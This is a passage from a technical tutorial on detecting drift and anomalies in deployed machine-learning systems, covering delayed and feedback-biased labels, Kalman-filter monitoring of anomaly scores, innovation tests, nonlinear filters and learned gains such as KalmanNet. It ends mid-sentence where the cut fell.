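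The estimate goes into the same comparison of bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use, and the false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the proxy labels are. Zhang and colleagues report faster detection than with true labels alone or with no labels, on tasks that include monitoring a language model with another model as the judge. But in every period the method needs some true labels from a random sample of current inputs. If the clinic follows up only its sickest patients, the correction will be wrong for everyone else.

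### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

The new strain at the clinic is a pure concept shift. Anomaly scores, predicted errors and labels from a fixed model cannot detect it, even with more data, because they depend only on the inputs.

Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 online transactions with artificial drift. A combination of label-free signals detected every case in which the inputs changed, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a reason to cause such drift, because fraud that looks like an ordinary purchase avoids detection.

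A monitor therefore needs a minimum rate of random labelling even when nothing looks wrong. If the clinic sees 1,000 patients a day and tests 1% of them at random, it takes about ten days to collect the 104 labels that the earlier bet needs to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. The clinic can shorten this by testing more patients once the first errors appear, as the hybrid monitor does.

### Delayed labels

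Many labels arrive long after the decision. Solozobov notes that card fraud usually comes to light days or weeks later, when customers report it, while insurance and medical outcomes can take months or years. Banks also need time to check and install a replacement model, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

A statistical test that needs fewer labels does little to shorten such delays. If the clinic labels 50 patients a day but each label takes 30 days to arrive, the 104 labels cover about two days of patients, and the alarm comes about 32 days after the change. An early proxy can help more, such as the share of patients who return within a week because they feel worse.

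The first labels to arrive can also mislead. A customer may report a fraud the next day, but the bank can only treat a purchase as genuine once enough time has passed without a complaint. Yesterday's labelled transactions are therefore mostly frauds. To avoid mistaking this for a sudden rise in fraud, the bank should compare groups of transactions at the same age, for example 60 days after purchase.

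### Labels altered by the system's decisions

A system's decisions can change the outcomes later used as labels. Suppose another model at the clinic flags 100 patients as likely to develop pneumonia, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 45 cases. The records then show 15 cases, so the share of correct warnings appears to be 15% instead of 60%. A monitor that uses these labels would raise an alarm because the model and the treatment had worked. Timans and colleagues cite the related argument that an effective model should change the world, so a distribution shift can be a sign of success.

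A model's decisions can also prevent labels from appearing. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, so its error rate covers only the people it approved. If the model starts rejecting good applicants, that error rate may not change. The bank can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, say one in 20, and count each of them 20 times when it estimates the overall error rate. The bank loses money when these loans fail.

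Withholding treatment from random patients would usually be unethical. Where possible, the clinic should choose a label that treatment cannot affect, such as a laboratory test from the first visit. There may be no such test for a prediction about future illness, so the clinic may have to estimate what would have happened without treatment.

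## Tracking a monitored score with a Kalman filter

When labels are late or missing, the site that adopted the AI system still has its anomaly scores. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates the underlying level of these noisy scores and corrects the estimate after each new score. It also predicts the next score, and a large prediction error may indicate an anomaly.

### A level that wanders

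Suppose the site averages the scores of the 69 or so photographs it receives each minute. It then rescales the averages so that they center on 0 in normal traffic, and so that random differences between photographs give them a variance of 1. The simplest state-space model for these averages is

x_t = x_(t−1) + w_t

y_t = x_t + v_t

where x_t is the hidden level in minute *t* and y_t is the measured score. The level takes a random step w_t each minute, with variance Q, and the measurement adds noise v_t, with variance R. Both follow bell curves centered on 0 and are independent over time. This assumption suits averages over a minute better than a network's raw outputs.

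The examples below use Q = 0.01 and R = 1, so the level typically moves by 0.1 a minute, a tenth of the typical noise. Because the random steps partly cancel, the level typically moves by √(nQ) over *n* minutes, or by 1 over 100 minutes.

### Predict, compare, update

The filter stores an estimate x̂ of the level and the variance P of that estimate's error. Each minute it makes four calculations:

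1. The predicted score is the current estimate x̂, since the level is as likely to rise as to fall. The level may have moved in the meantime, so the error variance grows to M = P + Q.
2. When the score arrives, the innovation is the difference between it and the prediction, e = y − x̂. Its variance is S = M + R.
3. The gain is K = M/S, the share of the innovation's variance that comes from uncertainty about the level.
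4. The new estimate is x̂ + Ke, and its error variance is (1 − K)M.

K is close to 0 when the measurements are noisy or the estimate is already precise, so a new score barely changes the estimate. If the estimate is very uncertain, K is close to 1 and the new score almost replaces it.

Starting from an error variance of 1, the gain is 0.50 for the first score, 0.34 for the second and 0.12 for the tenth. It settles at about 0.095, where each minute's random step adds as much uncertainty as the new score removes. At that point

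M = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2 ≈ 0.105

and S is about 1.105, so the innovations have a standard deviation of about 1.05. If the estimate is 0.20 and the next score is 1.20, the innovation is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.295.

### The settled filter is a moving average

Once the gain has settled, the update is

x̂_t = (1 − K) x̂_(t−1) + K y_t

This is an exponential moving average, in which the weight of a score shrinks by the same factor every minute. The latest score has a weight of 9.5%, the one before it 8.6%, and one from ten minutes earlier 3.5%. It reduces noise as much as a plain average of the latest 20 scores. The gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, and for small ratios it is close to √(Q/R).

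An operator who only wants a smoother line can therefore choose the gain K directly. The full filter is more useful when the quality of the measurements varies. If only seven photographs arrive in a quiet minute, R is about 10 for that minute and the gain drops to 0.01. If none arrive, the filter skips the update and the error variance grows by Q. The filter also computes S, which the site needs to judge whether an innovation is unusually large.

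Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between smoothing and delay on simulated robots and games with faulty sensors or motors. They averaged their detector's score over a window of recent steps. For faults of medium severity, widening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Their thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal steps. The site would need a much higher threshold, so its delays would be longer.

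### Testing the innovations

If the model is right, the innovations are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance S. The ratio e²/S then follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It exceeds 3.84 for 5% of normal scores and 10.8 for 0.1% of them. With one test a minute, a threshold of 10.8 gives about 1.4 false alarms a day.

Summing the ratios over a window uses more of the evidence. *Adaptive Filtering and Change Detection* (Gustafsson and Wahlberg, 2005) lists this among the standard tests. The sum of ten ratios averages 10 on normal traffic and exceeds 29.6 only 0.1% of the time. An upper limit on the sum can detect scores that have become more erratic, even if their level has not changed. A lower limit of about 1.5 can detect a fault that makes the software log the same score every minute, because the innovations then shrink toward zero.

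Knorn and Leith (2008), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Anomaly Detection in Software Appliances*, used a similar test to monitor the processor load of machines such as firewalls and web servers. Raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside its predicted range gave many false alarms. They therefore took the log-likelihood of each measurement,

log p = −½ (log(2πS) + e²/S)

and raised an alarm when its exponential moving average fell below a threshold. When S is constant, this is equivalent to smoothing e²/S. The test detected a bug that used up memory, a crash after memory ran out, and an artificial extra load of 10%, with no false alarms. Three faults are not much evidence, however, and one of them was simulated.

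Another check, called a whiteness test, is whether neighbouring innovations are uncorrelated. Over a day of 1,440 innovations, the correlation between neighbours should be within about 0.05 of zero. A positive correlation suggests that the gain is too low, so the estimate lags behind the level and several innovations in a row have the same sign. A negative correlation suggests that the gain is too high and the estimate overreacts to noise.

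The site needs to check both that the innovations are uncorrelated and that e²/S averages 1. If Q and R are both four times too large, their ratio is still right, so the gain is correct and the innovations are uncorrelated. But e²/S averages 0.25, and real anomalies look half as large as they should in standard deviations.

### Estimating Q and R from clean data

The site can estimate Q and R from a period of traffic that it accepts as normal. It runs the filter over these scores with different values and keeps the pair that maximizes the log-likelihood, which is, apart from a constant,

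−½ Σ_t (log S_t + e_t²/S_t)

The term e_t²/S_t penalizes variances that are too small for the innovations, and log S_t penalizes variances that are too large. With 10,000 minutes of clean data, about a week, this method estimates the gain of 0.095 with a standard error of about 0.004.

A quicker method uses the differences between successive scores. Their variance is Q + 2R and the covariance between neighbouring differences is −R, so the covariance gives R, and subtracting 2R from the variance gives Q. This estimates R well but Q badly, because Q is a small difference between two large numbers. With the same 10,000 minutes, the standard error of Q is about 0.03, three times Q.

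Setting R to the overall variance of the clean scores makes it too large, because that variance includes movements of the level as well as noise. If the noise variance is 1 and the level moves 2 above and below its average in a smooth daily wave, the wave adds 2 to the variance and R comes out at 3 instead of 1. Faults in the supposedly clean data also inflate R. If 2% of the minutes contain a fault that raises the score by 10, they add about 2 to the variance.

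An R that is too large hides anomalies by making large innovations look normal. With R set to 4, the filter calculates an innovation standard deviation of 2.05, so a sudden rise of 2 in the level produces an innovation of about one standard deviation. An alarm limit of three calculated standard deviations is almost six true ones, so the filter would rarely raise an alarm. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes the same problem when several filters are compared to find which best explains the data. Larger assumed variances make it harder to tell which filter is right.

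Knorn and Leith kept estimating the noise while their filter was running, so that nobody had to tune it for each machine:

R_t = α R_(t−1) + (1 − α) max(0, e_t² − M_t)

They set α very close to 1, so R changes slowly, but a fault can still raise it. With α = 0.99, a fault that makes the scores swing by 5 in either direction raises R from 1 to about 3.3 in ten minutes, which makes the rest of the fault look less unusual. The site can reduce this problem by pausing updates to the noise estimates whenever the innovations are suspiciously large.

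### How the filter absorbs drift

Suppose an app update makes every photograph slightly blurred, and the level jumps by 2. The first innovation after the jump is about 1.9 standard deviations on average. The estimate then moves toward the new level, so the average innovation shrinks to 0.905 times its previous value at each step. After ten more minutes, the average innovation is down to 0.7 standard deviations.

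Now suppose the photographs deteriorate gradually and the level rises by 0.01 a minute. After 200 minutes the level has also risen by 2, but the estimate has followed it closely. The table compares the two cases and gives the innovations in standard deviations.

| Minute | Level after a jump | Average innovation | Level during a gradual rise | Average innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
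| 10 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

If the score rises steadily by *c* a minute, the estimate eventually lags it by c/K. The average innovation settles at exactly c/√Q standard deviations, which here is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. With a limit of three standard deviations, this raises the share of flagged minutes from 0.27% to 0.28%. That increase is too small to notice, so a filter that adapts to the data can follow a drift it should report.

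With Q = 0.01, a normal level typically changes by 1.4 in 200 minutes, so a rise of 2 is fairly ordinary under the model. Lowering Q to 0.0001 raises the average innovation during the drift to one standard deviation, though only after a few hours. But it also lowers the gain to 0.01, so after a harmless jump the filter takes 69 minutes to cover half the distance to the new level.

The textbook chapter *Dealing with Change* treats estimating a stream's current statistics and detecting change in them as separate tasks. In a deployed AI system, even a good filter estimate of the monitored score's current level must therefore be compared with something else to detect a change.

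### Adding up the innovations

One remedy is to apply CUSUM, the running total of evidence, to the innovations. *Mean Shift Detection for State Space Models* explains that the raw observations are generally dependent, while the innovations are independent, as CUSUM requires. Severo and Gama (2006) used this combination to monitor the errors of a regression model in *Change Detection with Kalman Filter and CUSUM*.

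CUSUM on the innovations has only a limited time to detect a jump. The earlier CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation has a threshold of 7.35. If it runs on the standardized innovations, a jump of 2 raises its total to about 8 on average over 14 minutes, only just above the threshold. The total then falls, because the average innovation has dropped below the 0.5 that CUSUM subtracts each time. If chance keeps the total below the threshold during those 14 minutes, the filter absorbs the jump and later innovations no longer show it.

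Willsky and Jones (1976), in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps*, designed a test for jumps of unknown size at unknown times. It looks for the pattern that a jump leaves in the innovations. In the site's model, the pattern for a jump in minute θ is a series that starts at the size of the jump and shrinks by a factor of 1 − K each minute. For every candidate θ, the software computes

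d = Σ_j (1 − K)^j e_(θ+j) / S

a = Σ_j (1 − K)^(2j) / S

where *j* counts the minutes since θ. The estimated size of the jump is d/a, and d²/a measures the evidence for it. The software raises an alarm when the largest d²/a among the candidate times exceeds a threshold.

The next table shows how much the pattern helps. Each of the three tests checks for a jump of 2, ten minutes after it began, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

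| Test | Chance of detecting the jump |
|---|---|
| First innovation alone | 8% |
| Sum of ten squared innovations | 37% |
| Innovations weighted by the jump's pattern | 81% |

The last figure assumes the time of the jump is known. A search over many candidate times needs a higher threshold and detects fewer jumps. Willsky limits the search to a sliding window of recent times. A 20-minute window is enough for the site, because the innovations from the first 20 minutes after a jump contain 98% of the total evidence about it.

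The pattern of successive innovations can also show what kind of anomaly has occurred. If the score is 2 too high for a single minute, that minute's innovation averages 1.9 standard deviations, the same as for a lasting jump. The next innovation averages −0.18, because the estimate has moved up and the score has returned to normal. After a lasting jump, it averages 1.72.

This test uses one filter to detect changes that add something to the level or the measurement. For other changes, such as an increase in noise, Willsky describes a bank of filters with different models. Each model's probability rises or falls depending on how well its filter predicts. If a model is wrong for a long time, the computer can round its probability to zero, and it can then never rise again. Willsky therefore sets a lower bound on every probability, between 0.001 and 0.00001 depending on the application.

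None of these methods solves the problem of gradual drift. *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, a standard book on such tests, defines an abrupt change as instantaneous or very fast compared with the time between measurements. A rise that takes 200 minutes is far slower. By standard formulas, a CUSUM tuned to an average innovation of 0.1 and allowed one false alarm a week would take about ten hours to detect it, and the level would have risen by 6 by then.

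After 200 minutes, the drift would shift the statistic of a likelihood ratio test on the innovations by only 1.4 standard deviations, even if the test were given the drift's exact start and slope. No test can do better if the model of normal scores allows the level to wander. If the normal level is constant, the drift shifts the statistic of the best test on the same scores by 16 standard deviations.

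### Comparing the level with a fixed baseline

The most effective way to detect drift is therefore to compare the estimated level with a fixed baseline. If the normal level is constant at 0, noise gives the site's moving average a standard deviation of 0.22. An alarm that triggers when the average is more than 0.85 from zero gives roughly one false alarm a week. It detects the gradual rise after about an hour and a half, while CUSUM on the innovations takes ten hours.

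However, a fixed baseline is useful only if the normal level stays near it. If the level does wander with Q = 0.01, it will often cross 0.85 within hours even when nothing is wrong. The filter cannot determine which movements are acceptable, so the site's operators have to decide that from clean data and their knowledge of the service.

A baseline can also vary with time without adapting to live data. In their simulations, Mittag and colleagues compared each score with clean scores from the same step of an episode. Compared with a single baseline for all steps, this raised the AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by about 16 steps for faults of medium severity. The site could compute the normal score for each time of day from several weeks of clean data and subtract it from the live score before filtering.

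Knorn and Leith included the cycle in the filter itself. Processor load on their machine peaked every minute because of scheduled tasks, and they measured it every five seconds. Their hidden state therefore contained 12 levels, one for each point in the cycle, and the filter moved to the next level at each step. A daily cycle measured every minute would need 1,440 levels. To keep the state small, they modelled irregular or less frequent tasks separately, using the machine's event log to predict the load that each task would cause. Because the levels kept adapting to new measurements, a permanent fault would eventually become part of the normal cycle.

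Martin, in *Recent Results on "Approximations to Optimal Alarm Systems for Anomaly Detection"*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, combines a fixed limit with the filter's predictions. The operator chooses a critical score L and a number of steps *d* to look ahead. The alarm sounds when the probability that the score will cross L within those steps reaches a limit P_b. In theory, this rule gives the fewest false alarms for a given chance of detection. The exact alarm region has no simple formula, so Martin uses an approximation, which raises an alarm if, for any step *i* from 0 to *d*,

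|ŷ_(t+i)| ≥ L + √V_i × Φ⁻¹(P_b)

Here ŷ_(t+i) is the predicted score, V_i is the variance of its error, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For P_b = 10%, that number is −1.28, so the more uncertain the prediction, the further below the critical score it triggers an alarm. In the site's model, with L = 3 and a look-ahead of ten minutes, the alarm sounds when the estimated level reaches about 1.6. The gradual rise would trigger it after about 170 minutes, roughly two hours before the level itself reached 3.

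Martin compared this rule with two simpler alarms, one based on the current score and the other on a single predicted score. In calculations for a generic oscillating system, the new rule had the highest AUROC at every look-ahead, and its AUROC was at least 0.95 up to five steps ahead. The calculations assumed the model was exactly right, which favours a rule that relies heavily on it. Martin also proposes using another algorithm's composite anomaly score as the input, which is how the adoption site would apply the method.

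### Combining several scores

A Kalman filter can also track several anomaly scores at once and combine them. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does this for video from cameras in cars. Its detector, Xen, uses four scores. Two measure how badly neural networks predict or reconstruct the scene, one measures how unusual the relative motion between two road users is, and one measures how erratically a single road user moves.

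The method first subtracts each score's mean on normal video and divides by its standard deviation, which puts all four scores on a similar scale. The filter then tracks a hidden level for each score and a fifth hidden quantity, the final score, which is the average of the four levels. It uses R = 1 and Q = 0.1 for every score. Because these settings are the same for all four, the filter in effect smooths the average of the scores, and its gain for each level settles at about 0.27.

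The table gives the AUROC on 1,490 test videos, each of which contains one anomaly. The best earlier method reached 0.684.

| Scores combined | Filter starts when all scores are available | Filter starts with the video |
|---|---|---|
| Two scene scores | 0.691 | 0.714 |
| Scene and interaction scores | 0.725 | 0.739 |
| All four scores | 0.744 | 0.751 |

Adding scores clearly helps, but the comparison does not show how much the filter contributes, because every version uses it. Starting the filter early may help partly because most of the test videos begin with normal driving, which matches the normal value Xen fills in until a score is available. Ji and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink in longer videos.

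An average works best when several scores rise together. Suppose four independent scores each have a standard deviation of 1, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.5. If all four are 2 above normal, the average is four standard deviations above normal, which exceeds the limit of 3.3 for a 0.1% false alarm rate. If one score is 4 above normal and the others are normal, the average is only two standard deviations above normal and stays below the limit. Testing the scores separately at the same overall false alarm rate, with a limit of about 3.7 for each, would detect the single score at 4 but miss the four scores at 2.

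A chi-square test on all the innovations together is a compromise. It uses the Mahalanobis formula, eᵀS⁻¹e, where *e* is now the list of innovations and S is their covariance matrix. If the innovations are independent with variance 1, both examples give 16, just below the 0.1% threshold of 18.5 for four scores. The site could run the average and the separate tests side by side, allowing each half of the false alarms. The separate tests would also show which score caused an alarm. Ji and colleagues likewise keep the four levels separate and use them to judge whether an anomaly involves the car carrying the camera, which may need to react immediately, or only other road users.

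## Where neural network outputs break the Kalman filter's assumptions

The Kalman filter did well on the adoption site's scores because the examples used one-minute averages and assumed the filter's model was correct. A neural network's raw outputs fit that model badly. The filter suits slowly changing averages of logits or energies but is a poor fit for probabilities, and it adds nothing when requests are unrelated and the site has to judge each one separately.

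### What optimality requires

The model behind the filter has one linear rule for the hidden state and another for the measurement:

x_t = F x_(t−1) + w_t

y_t = H x_t + v_t

The site's wandering level is the case in which F and H are both 1. If the operator knows F, H and the noise variances Q and R, and the noise has zero mean and is independent over time, the Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error of all filters that combine the measurements linearly. If the noise is also Gaussian, no nonlinear filter has a smaller mean squared error either. Ni, Revach and Shlezinger (2023) write in *Adaptive KalmanNet* that the filter is sensitive to mistakes in the model.

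These results concern the estimate, but a monitor depends just as much on the innovation variance S, because its alarm limit is a multiple of √S. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) points out that most studies of nonlinear filters report only the error of the estimate and ignore whether the calculated uncertainty is right.

### Probabilities stop at 0 and 1

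Suppose the site filters the classifier's top probability, which is usually near 0.98, and the innovations have a standard deviation of 0.05. The upper alarm limit, three standard deviations above the estimate, is 1.13. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the filter can never raise an alarm for unusually high confidence.

The noise in a predicted probability also shrinks near 0 and 1. A small change in the log-odds (with two classes, the difference between their logits) changes the probability *p* by p(1 − p) times as much. If the log-odds vary by 0.1, the probability varies by about 0.025 near 0.5 but only about 0.001 near 0.99. The variances differ by a factor of more than 600, so no single value of the measurement noise variance R fits both.

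### Noise that varies, persists or has heavy tails

A classifier's scores often vary less on sharp daytime photographs than on dim evening ones. Suppose the noise variance of the site's averages is 1 by day and 4 in the evening, but the filter uses R = 1 throughout. A limit of three standard deviations, as calculated by the filter, flags one minute in 370 by day and one in eight in the evening.

Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values more often than a bell curve with the same variance. Innovations that follow a bell curve exceed 3.29 standard deviations 0.1% of the time, which causes about 1.4 false alarms a day. If they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, they do so 1.1% of the time, which causes about 15. Extreme values also distort the estimate. At a gain of 0.095, a score 20 above the estimate raises it by 1.9, and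 ordinary scores take about seven minutes to undo half of that increase.

Errors persist when one user uploads a whole litter over several minutes. Suppose each minute's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the last, and the correlation halves with every further minute. If the true level is constant, the standard deviation of the filter's estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.36. The estimate is then more than 0.85 from zero about 2% of the time, or 28 minutes a day, whereas with independent noise the same fixed limit gave about one false alarm a week. Fitting Q to such data also makes the filter absorb real drifts sooner, because persistent noise looks like a moving level and the fitted Q and the gain come out too high.

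### User requests obey no law of motion

An aircraft's position and velocity follow the laws of mechanics, so a designer can take F from physics. No equation predicts the next photograph on the adoption site from the last one. The random walk in the site's model is a convenient way to describe slow changes in the mix of traffic, but it is inaccurate over long periods. Under the model, with Q = 0.01, the level typically moves by about 10 in a week, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Real traffic is more likely to return to roughly the same level every day.

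A better linear rule pulls the level back toward a baseline *b*:

x_t − b = φ (x_(t−1) − b) + w_t

With φ = 0.99 and the same Q, the level's standard deviation settles at 0.71 instead of growing without limit. The Kalman filter can use this rule without changes to its equations, but the operator still has to choose *b* and φ from clean data.

Even this rule helps little with single requests. If successive scores are independent, the best prediction of the next score is the long-run average, so the best gain is zero. The innovation is then just the score minus its average, which the site could have computed without a filter.

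### Confident answers to strange inputs

The most serious failure occurs when the classifier's score doesn't separate anomalous inputs from ordinary ones, whether or not the scores are Gaussian. If the classifier is as confident about foxes as about real dogs, 700 foxes in a row produce innovations near zero. No filter can recover a difference that is missing from the score, so the site needs a different measurement, such as a feature distance or a range check, before filtering can help.

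### The extended Kalman filter on a probability

The extended Kalman filter (EKF) is one way to handle a curved relation between state and measurement. It replaces the curve with a straight line at the current estimate and then applies the ordinary equations (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024, *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*).

Let the hidden state *x* be the log-odds of "dog", and let the measurement be the probability:

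y = p(x) + v, where p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The slope of the curve is H = p(1 − p), and the gain is

K = M H / (H² M + R)

where M is again the variance of the predicted state. Suppose the estimate is 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, and M = 1. The slope is 0.0099. It is tempting to assume very little noise, because the software records the probability exactly, so suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. The gain is then about 100.

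Now the classifier outputs 0.5. The innovation is −0.49, and the filter lowers the log-odds estimate by 49. The log-odds of 0.5 are 0, so the estimate should have fallen by only 4.6. The filter overshoots because the curve is almost flat at 0.99, and the filter treats it as equally flat down to 0.5.

The new estimate is −44.4, which puts the probability of a dog at practically zero. The curve is even flatter there, with a slope of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so the gain is also practically zero. Further readings of 0.5, or even 0.99, will not move the estimate back.

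Assuming more noise causes the opposite error, an update that is too small. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the gain falls to 0.98 and the estimate moves by only −0.5. Calculating the average state exactly under the same assumptions gives a change of −3.3.

### Unscented and particle filters

The unscented Kalman filter (UKF) evaluates the curve at a few chosen values of the state, called sigma points, instead of using the curve's slope. It then computes the weighted mean and variance of the results. With one state variable, three points are enough. A common choice is the current estimate, with a weight of 2/3, and the points √3 standard deviations to either side, with a weight of 1/6 each. In the example, the points 2.9, 4.6 and 6.3 become probabilities of 0.946, 0.990 and 0.998.

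A particle filter draws many random values of the state, weights each by how likely the measurement would be given that value, and draws a new set from these values with probability proportional to their weights. The table compares how all three filters' estimates move after the reading of 0.5.

| Method | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EKF | −49.0 | −0.5 |
| UKF | −24.4 | −0.7 |
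| Particle filter, a million particles | about −4.6 | about −3.3 |
| Exact calculation | −4.6 | −3.3 |

The UKF halves the overshoot but is still wrong by a factor of five. Giraldo-Grueso, Popov and Zanetti explain in *A Neural-Network-Based Gaussian Nonlinear Filter* that this is because the UKF, like the EKF, corrects the estimate in proportion to the innovation. All three sigma points lie on the flat part of the curve, so the constant of proportionality is far too large for a reading of 0.5.

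The particle filter has no such restriction, but it wastes most of its computation. With the smaller noise, only a few of the million particles start near zero, and the closest one gets nearly all the weight. With 10,000 particles, the lowest would typically start near 0.7, so the estimate would move by about −3.9. The particles would also be copies of one value, so their spread would greatly understate the uncertainty.

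These computing demands grow with the number of dimensions. The UKF needs 2L + 1 sigma points, where L counts the state variables and, in the version that Giraldo-Grueso and colleagues use, the noise variables too. An embedding of 768 numbers, with 768 noise variables each for the state and the measurement, needs 4,609 points per update. The EKF needs only one pass and the slopes, but it stores a covariance matrix with about 590,000 entries, and the time its matrix calculations take grows with the cube of the dimension. Particle filters usually scale worst. If each independent dimension leaves only half the particles plausible, 20 dimensions leave about one in a million.

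The ensemble Kalman filter is a compromise for very large states, such as those in weather forecasting. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe it as using a set of particles in place of the covariance matrix and applying a Kalman correction to each particle. This avoids slopes and the large matrix, but each correction is still proportional to the innovation.

Kuang and Lin compared filters on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of air convection with three variables. A neural network predicted the next state, and the filters received noisy measurements of one variable. Earlier studies had measured this system every 0.001 to 0.01 time units, intervals so short that its motion is nearly straight. Kuang and Lin measured it once per time unit, which is roughly one cycle. The table gives each filter's typical error before and after it used the new measurement.

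| Filter | Error of the prediction | Error after the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| EKF | 21.4 | 71.1 |
| Best unscented version | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Analytic method | 15.2 | 9.76 |

The EKF's estimates were less accurate than a constant estimate would have been. Another unscented filter, with differently tuned sigma points, had errors about ten times larger than the EKF's.

One analytic method uses formulas to calculate the mean and covariance after each layer of the network. For example, if the input to a sine function follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance ν, the output averages e^(−ν/2) sin μ. A linear approximation gives sin μ regardless of the variance. The method is useful when a network serves as the model inside the filter. It does not make a classifier's probabilities follow a bell curve, and it still assumes independent noise.

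### Filter logits or energies, and average them

The easiest fix is to use the log-odds as the measurement instead of the probability. The measurement rule is then a straight line with a slope of 1, and when noise is low, a reading of 0.5 correctly moves the estimate by −4.6. The software should log the logits directly, because single-precision arithmetic rounds a probability to 1 once it is within about 0.00000003 of 1, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite.

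The log-odds of "dog" would still be a bad choice for this site. They might be near +5 for dogs and −5 for cats, so they would jump back and forth as ordinary uploads arrive. Neither the energy nor the gap between the two largest logits depends on which animal is in the picture. Unlike the gap, the energy also preserves the overall level of the logits.

Averaging over a minute helps further. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores with finite variance approaches a bell curve, even if the single scores are skewed. If single scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, 1.7% of them exceed a one-sided limit that only 0.1% would exceed under a bell curve. For averages of 69 scores, 0.25% exceed the corresponding limit, still more than double the target. The improvement is smaller if the scores are not independent, for example because half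 the photographs in a minute come from one user.

Averaging hides single anomalies. One photograph of a fox that scores ten standard deviations above normal raises the average for its minute by only 1.2 of the average's standard deviations. The site therefore has to keep its threshold on single photographs alongside the filter.

### Limit the influence of extreme values

Duran-Martin and colleagues designed a filter, WoLF, that gives less weight to measurements far from the prediction. For a single score, one version amounts to replacing R with

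R + e² / c²

where *e* is the innovation and *c* sets how quickly the weight falls. A large innovation makes the filter treat that measurement as noisy. With the site's settings and c = 3, a score 20 above the estimate raises it by 0.05 instead of 1.9. No single score can raise it by more than 0.15, and an innovation of 1 has almost its usual effect.

The WoLF update takes about as much computation as the ordinary Kalman update. Other robust filters are slower because they repeat an optimization for each measurement or draw many samples. On tracking problems, chaotic systems and the online training of networks, WoLF matched or beat the robust filters it was compared with. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily large outlier has only a limited effect on the result.

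Another version ignores any measurement whose distance from the prediction exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is four standard deviations of the noise and the level jumps by 10, the estimate stays near the old level and the innovations stay large, whereas the ordinary filter would absorb most of the jump within 20 minutes. The large innovations are useful for monitoring, but the outdated estimate would be a fault at a site where only a good estimate of the current level is needed. The robust filter still follows a slow drift, because each step is small.

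### Measure the noise and calibrate the limits

The site can estimate R separately for every minute, without modeling how noise depends on the input, by dividing the variance of that minute's scores by their number. With 69 roughly bell-shaped scores, this estimate has a standard error of about 17%, and it adjusts to erratic evenings. As with the running noise estimate of Knorn and Leith, a fault can raise R, so the site should monitor R as a separate score. The estimate also misses noise that affects every photograph in a minute equally.

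One can handle correlated noise by adding it to the hidden state with its own transition rule, so that the filter estimates the level and the persistent error together. Keeping only one photograph per user is simpler and needs no extra parameters.

Even if S still contains errors, the operator can set the alarm limit from clean data by running the filter on normal traffic, dividing each innovation by its calculated standard deviation, and choosing the limit that 0.1% of the results exceed. With the heavy-tailed innovations described earlier, that limit is about 7.5 standard deviations instead of 3.3. Only about ten results in a week of clean data exceed it, so the actual false alarm rate could easily be a third higher or lower than planned. If evenings are noisier than mornings, they need a separate limit.

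Calibration corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't make the filter more sensitive. With the limit at 7.5 standard deviations, many real jumps stay below it, and a robust update or a better score then helps the site more.

### Learning the gain

KalmanNet, which Guy Revach and colleagues developed, keeps the Kalman filter's cycle of prediction and correction but computes the gain K with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network receives the innovations and recent changes in the measurements. The designer needs approximate rules for the state and the measurement but not Q or R.

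*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains that training compares the estimated states with the true ones, without using the correct gain as a target. The need for true states is a problem for the adoption site, because nobody observes the true level of its scores. The site would have to train on simulated streams, and the filter's performance would then depend on how realistic they were.

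KalmanNet also does not compute the variance of its estimate. Without that variance, the site cannot compute S, so it could judge whether an innovation of 2 was unusual only by comparing it with innovations from clean data. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Falcon, Mortada and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that estimates its error covariance, and examines how it performs when the measurements change over time in ways absent from its training data.

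Adaptive KalmanNet adds a small network that adjusts the learned gain to the ratio between state noise and measurement noise. Ni and colleagues trained it on four noise settings, and in simulations it worked at other settings without retraining. It matched the classical filter when the noise followed a bell curve, where the classical filter is optimal, and clearly beat it when the noise followed an exponential distribution. The method needs an outside estimate of the noise ratio, though a rough one is enough. The site has little to gain from it for minute averages that are close to a bell curve.

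### When the learned filter is itself out of distribution

A learned gain can fail on data unlike its training set, so the monitor may need a monitor. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, add a second network, CPDNet, which reads KalmanNet's recent innovations and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how unreliable the filter has become. The method works as follows:

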